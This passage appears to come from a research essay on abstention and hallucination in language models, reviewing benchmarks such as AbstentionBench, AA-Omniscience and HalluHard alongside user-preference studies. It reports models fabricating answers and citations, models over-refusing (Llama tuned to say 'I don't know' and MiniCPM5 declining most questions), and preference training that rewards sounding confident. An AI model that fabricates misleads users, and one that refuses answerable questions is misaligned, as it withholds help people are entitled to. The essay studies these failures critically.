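The tester should decide what would count as failure before seeing the results. The clearest failure would be a gate whose selective risk is no lower than that of a simple confidence threshold at the same coverage. If the answers the gate withheld were right as often as the ones it released, it would be no better than withholding at random.

A policy can be good at choosing which answers to withhold and still withhold too many. This happens when it loses more than $L$ right answers for each wrong one it prevents, where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. Testers should count the right answers lost and the wrong answers prevented, using the mix of questions that users actually ask.

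The case for the policy would also weaken if the improvement disappeared when unanswerable questions closely resembled answerable ones, or when people graded the answers instead of an automatic grader. Either result would suggest that the original improvement reflected surface clues in the questions or grading errors. In a trial with users, the policy would fail if people who received refusals ended up with as many false beliefs as those who received the unfiltered answers.

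A large test can detect an effect too small to matter, so the tester should also set a minimum worthwhile improvement. Moon did this when testing whether models that are told how likely an answer is to be right respond to a stated threshold. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Chance alone would produce a score that high in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests, but Moon had decided in advance to count anything clearly below 0.10 as a failure.

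## What have the measurements shown so far?

Few published measurements meet the standard just described. Most compare different models, which differ in what they know as well as in how readily they decline, so the results can't show how a fail-closed policy would affect any one model. They do show how often recent models fabricate. A smaller number of experiments changed one thing about a model and measured the effect.

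### AbstentionBench, then and now

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, is the usual baseline. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. The researchers tested 20 models and mainly reported abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest averages, but neither led on every dataset. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall. On school mathematics, models that solved more problems also declined more of the unanswerable ones, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models abstained less.

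Two comparisons come closer to showing how training changes a single model. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, and worse even in mathematics and science. Letting the reasoning models think for longer raised their accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. They also followed Tülu 3, an open model, through its training stages. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned to follow instructions and match human preferences, then got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify. Two pairs of models and one training sequence are a small sample, but the result agrees with what Shi and colleagues found when they trained models only on solvable problems.

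The most direct test of a policy used a system prompt that described when a model should abstain. The prompt raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, so most refusals were still justified. However, precision doesn't measure how many correct answers the prompt prevented. Kirichenko and colleagues also doubt that a prompt can fix a model's inability to reason about uncertainty.

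Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran the benchmark on newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and compared them with 8-billion-parameter models they had trained themselves. Their training used a variant of the three-way reward that favours abstaining when most of a model's attempts at a question fail and discourages it when most succeed. On questions with no known answer, the small model had a higher abstention F1, which combines precision and recall, than all three commercial models. That fits the earlier finding that size does little for abstention. The commercial models were more accurate, especially on current events.

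F1 can make a cautious model look better than it is. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that declines every question has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67. Pan and colleagues report an average F1 of 71.9 for their new reward, but their results give little evidence that it is better than the ordinary three-way reward. It scored higher on 17 of 31 datasets, and 31 coin tosses would give at least 17 heads about 36% of the time. Each result also comes from a single training run, and another comparison in the paper gives the ordinary reward an average of 72.5.

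The choice of starting model mattered more than the training method. On unanswerable mathematics problems, every trained version of Qwen3-8B scored above 90, while the Llama 3.1 8B versions scored about 75 to 79. Training Llama to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers on questions beyond its knowledge made it decline to answer too often. As a result, its accuracy on one dataset was 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods.

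### A year of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience offers a longer record because Artificial Analysis tests new models as they come out. At its launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the Omniscience Index with 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model soon took the lead, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than the previous best.

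The table shows results for some of the leading models since then. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, from Jackson and colleagues, and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The number of wrong answers is the number of right answers minus the score. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the numbers of right and wrong answers are both calculated from its score and its hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The calculations use rounded figures, and "neither" includes a few partly correct answers.

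| Model | Score | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |

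The scores rose mostly because the models had more knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers nearly doubled, but wrong answers fell only from 31 to 24. When Claude 4.1 Opus couldn't give the right answer, it declined about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Fable 5.1. The questions that a more knowledgeable model still gets wrong may be ones on which its errors are harder to recognise, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model is less cautious.

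Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set, so the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is probably larger than it looks.

Two releases improved mainly by guessing less. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy was 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Together, these figures imply about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points, so the number of wrong answers must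 have fallen by more than 45%.

These are the most encouraging results so far on whether leading models can learn to decline. But each compares two models that may differ in many ways, so neither isolates the effect of a policy. The improvement has also been uneven. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the change of questions may account for some of the difference. OpenAI's tests with missing images had already shown that a later version can lose an earlier one's gains.

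### Does a low rate make a model useful?

Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the current test. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out at about 57%, and its accuracy is 79%. Artificial Analysis doesn't state the Gemini models' accuracy in its summary of the leaders, but the rankings limit how high it can be. The third-highest score is 64, and neither Gemini model is in the top three. If a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and gets 4% of the rest wrong, its score is

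$$100\,[a-0.04(1-a)]$$

For this to be no higher than 64, the model can get at most about 65% of the questions right, well below Fable's 79%.

If Argon got 50% of the questions right, for example, it would get 2% wrong and decline nearly all the rest. Fable would then give 29 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Argon. By the earlier scoring rule, Argon would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer did good. If Argon got 65% right, the break-even would fall to about 1.3. A pharmacist might therefore prefer Argon, while a quiz player might prefer Fable. This comparison doesn't account for needless refusals by Argon, which the test doesn't measure.

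A very small model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer almost no questions. MiniCPM5-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 1% on the original test, the lowest of any model. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), its score was −1 because it declined the vast majority of questions. Together, these figures mean it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. It is still a better source than other models of its size, several of which scored between −83 and −89, but it would almost never give a user an answer.

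The hallucination rate of its larger relative, MiniCPM5-2B, is more misleading. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and had a hallucination rate of 22%, well under half of Fable 5.2's. But it answered about 20 of every 100 questions wrongly, so roughly seven in ten of its answers were wrong, compared with about one in eight of Fable's.

At least one user took the 1% figure to mean that MiniCPM5-1B was close to an ideal system for looking up knowledge, and asked why its developers hadn't advertised it. The developers replied on the page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* that a small model can achieve such a figure by refusing often, and that readers should consider it alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered.

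Another problem is that Artificial Analysis now combines these figures in a way that can reward a model for withholding right answers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore earn a third of the credit available for these two measures. If Fable 5.2 declined one more question in 100 that it would have answered correctly, it would lose 0.10 points for accuracy but gain 0.13 points because its hallucination rate would fall from 12/21 to 12/22. The benchmark's own score, right answers minus wrong ones, would go down.

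### Long answers with citations

Short factual questions make declining easy, since a model either gives the whole answer or withholds it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations closer to ordinary use, starting from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The instructions required citations for factual claims.

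A language model judged the replies. Outside programming, it split them into claims and looked up the cited sources, including the full text of papers. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge marked a whole reply as hallucinated if it included a non-existent package or function. The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

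| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Without search, a model has to cite sources from memory, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts against it, so the high rates don't mean that most of what these models wrote was false. In a fail-closed system that requires positive support, though, the gate still has to stop unsupported citations, even when the claim is true. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have a rate of about 1% on LongFact, an older test about well-documented subjects, whereas GPT-5 averaged 71.8% on HalluHard.

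Comparing the same model with and without search gives stronger evidence than comparing models from different companies. Search helped most where the models had been weakest, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 on legal cases, and Claude did slightly worse at programming with it. Search mainly reduced invented sources. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% still had content that the source didn't support. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A check that only confirmed that each cited paper existed would therefore miss most of the unsupported claims.

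The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content, in a sample of about 120 claims. This agreement is high enough to trust a fall from 60% to 30%, but a difference of two or three points between models means little.

Between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply also appeared in later replies. The rate of hallucination rose over the conversation in subjects that needed citations, but it fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions there became narrower. A gate that checks every reply before the user sees it might prevent some of the repeated errors, provided the software also keeps rejected claims out of the conversation the model reads next.

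Fan and colleagues then tested directly when models decline to answer, using 350 short questions. Some were about invented artworks and papers, and others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and fabricated answers more often when it was obscure. The researchers suggest that a model has usually encountered enough traces of an obscure work to encourage a guess. This is further evidence against testing a gate only on invented names.

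Reasoning had mixed effects on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The harm to abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 therefore does not apply to all reasoning models.

### Fewer errors at the same coverage

The most informative results compare models that answer the same share of questions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both answered about 91% of AA-Omniscience questions. Errors among those answers fell from 26% to 13%, on a harder set of questions. This is a large reduction in fabrication, but it came from a more knowledgeable model and isn't evidence about gates or refusals.

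Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 77% of questions, down from 94% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the share of answers that were wrong fell from about 40% to 29%. Withholding answers at random would have left that share at about 40%, so the newer model wasn't simply answering less. The figures don't show whether it also made fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro would have if the older model had answered only the 77% of questions it was most confident about.

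HalluHard found that turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning at high effort cut its rate of unsupported claims on legal questions from 46.4% to 25.7%. The number of checked claims rose from 1,267 to 1,477, so the model didn't achieve the lower rate by saying less. HalluHard checked at most five claims per reply, though, so this is only a rough measure of how much the model wrote. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% while its checked claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, which means about 100 more unsupported claims.

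Three experiments described earlier also compared results at equal coverage. Joren and colleagues found that adding a sufficiency check to a confidence score usually helped. The prompt that Zong and colleagues tested beat a ranking by stated confidence on two of three models, but Zhang and colleagues found that the three-way reward hardly improved the choice of when to abstain.

The agreement rule that Kalai and colleagues applied to Gemini 3 Pro clearly did better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. It withheld 29 answers per 100 questions, and 19 of them were wrong. Withholding 29 at random would have caught about 8 wrong answers. The rule has not been compared with another method that withholds the same number of answers, so a confidence score that needs less computation might have done as well.

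These results support checks that use information the model hasn't already used, such as whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. There is less evidence that training a model to abstain makes it better at choosing when to answer than a good threshold would.

### Chatbots in daily use

Researchers running benchmarks usually ask each question once, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

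Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. A conditional answer, with one rule for Scotland and another for England, would have avoided that error without a refusal. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

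Daily repetition is the most useful part of this design, because a gate that withholds an unsupported claim one day and releases it the next isn't reliable. However, repeating the same 22 questions doesn't broaden what the study tests. The study compares products as they are, so it can't show whether a stricter policy would have prevented the errors or how many good answers such a policy would have blocked.

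### What users prefer

Users' preferences also give companies a commercial reason to avoid refusals. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ran experiments with a total of 300 people and found that 69% preferred a confident falsehood to an admission that the model didn't know. They also found that 61% preferred a reply that left its false statements unmarked to one that marked them. Asking people to judge whether statements were true reduced these preferences only slightly.

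The reply people prefer in an experiment may not be the one that serves them best. Someone who chooses the more confident of two replies about a historical event loses nothing if it is wrong, but a patient who receives a wrong dose may be badly hurt. Developers often train models on such preferences, which would teach a model to sound sure. A company that tested a fail-closed system only by asking users for ratings could conclude that the system had made the product worse, even if it had prevented many errors.

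Ratings also can't show what people do after a refusal. Wu's database system was used for a long time, but there is no record of what users lost when it refused to answer.
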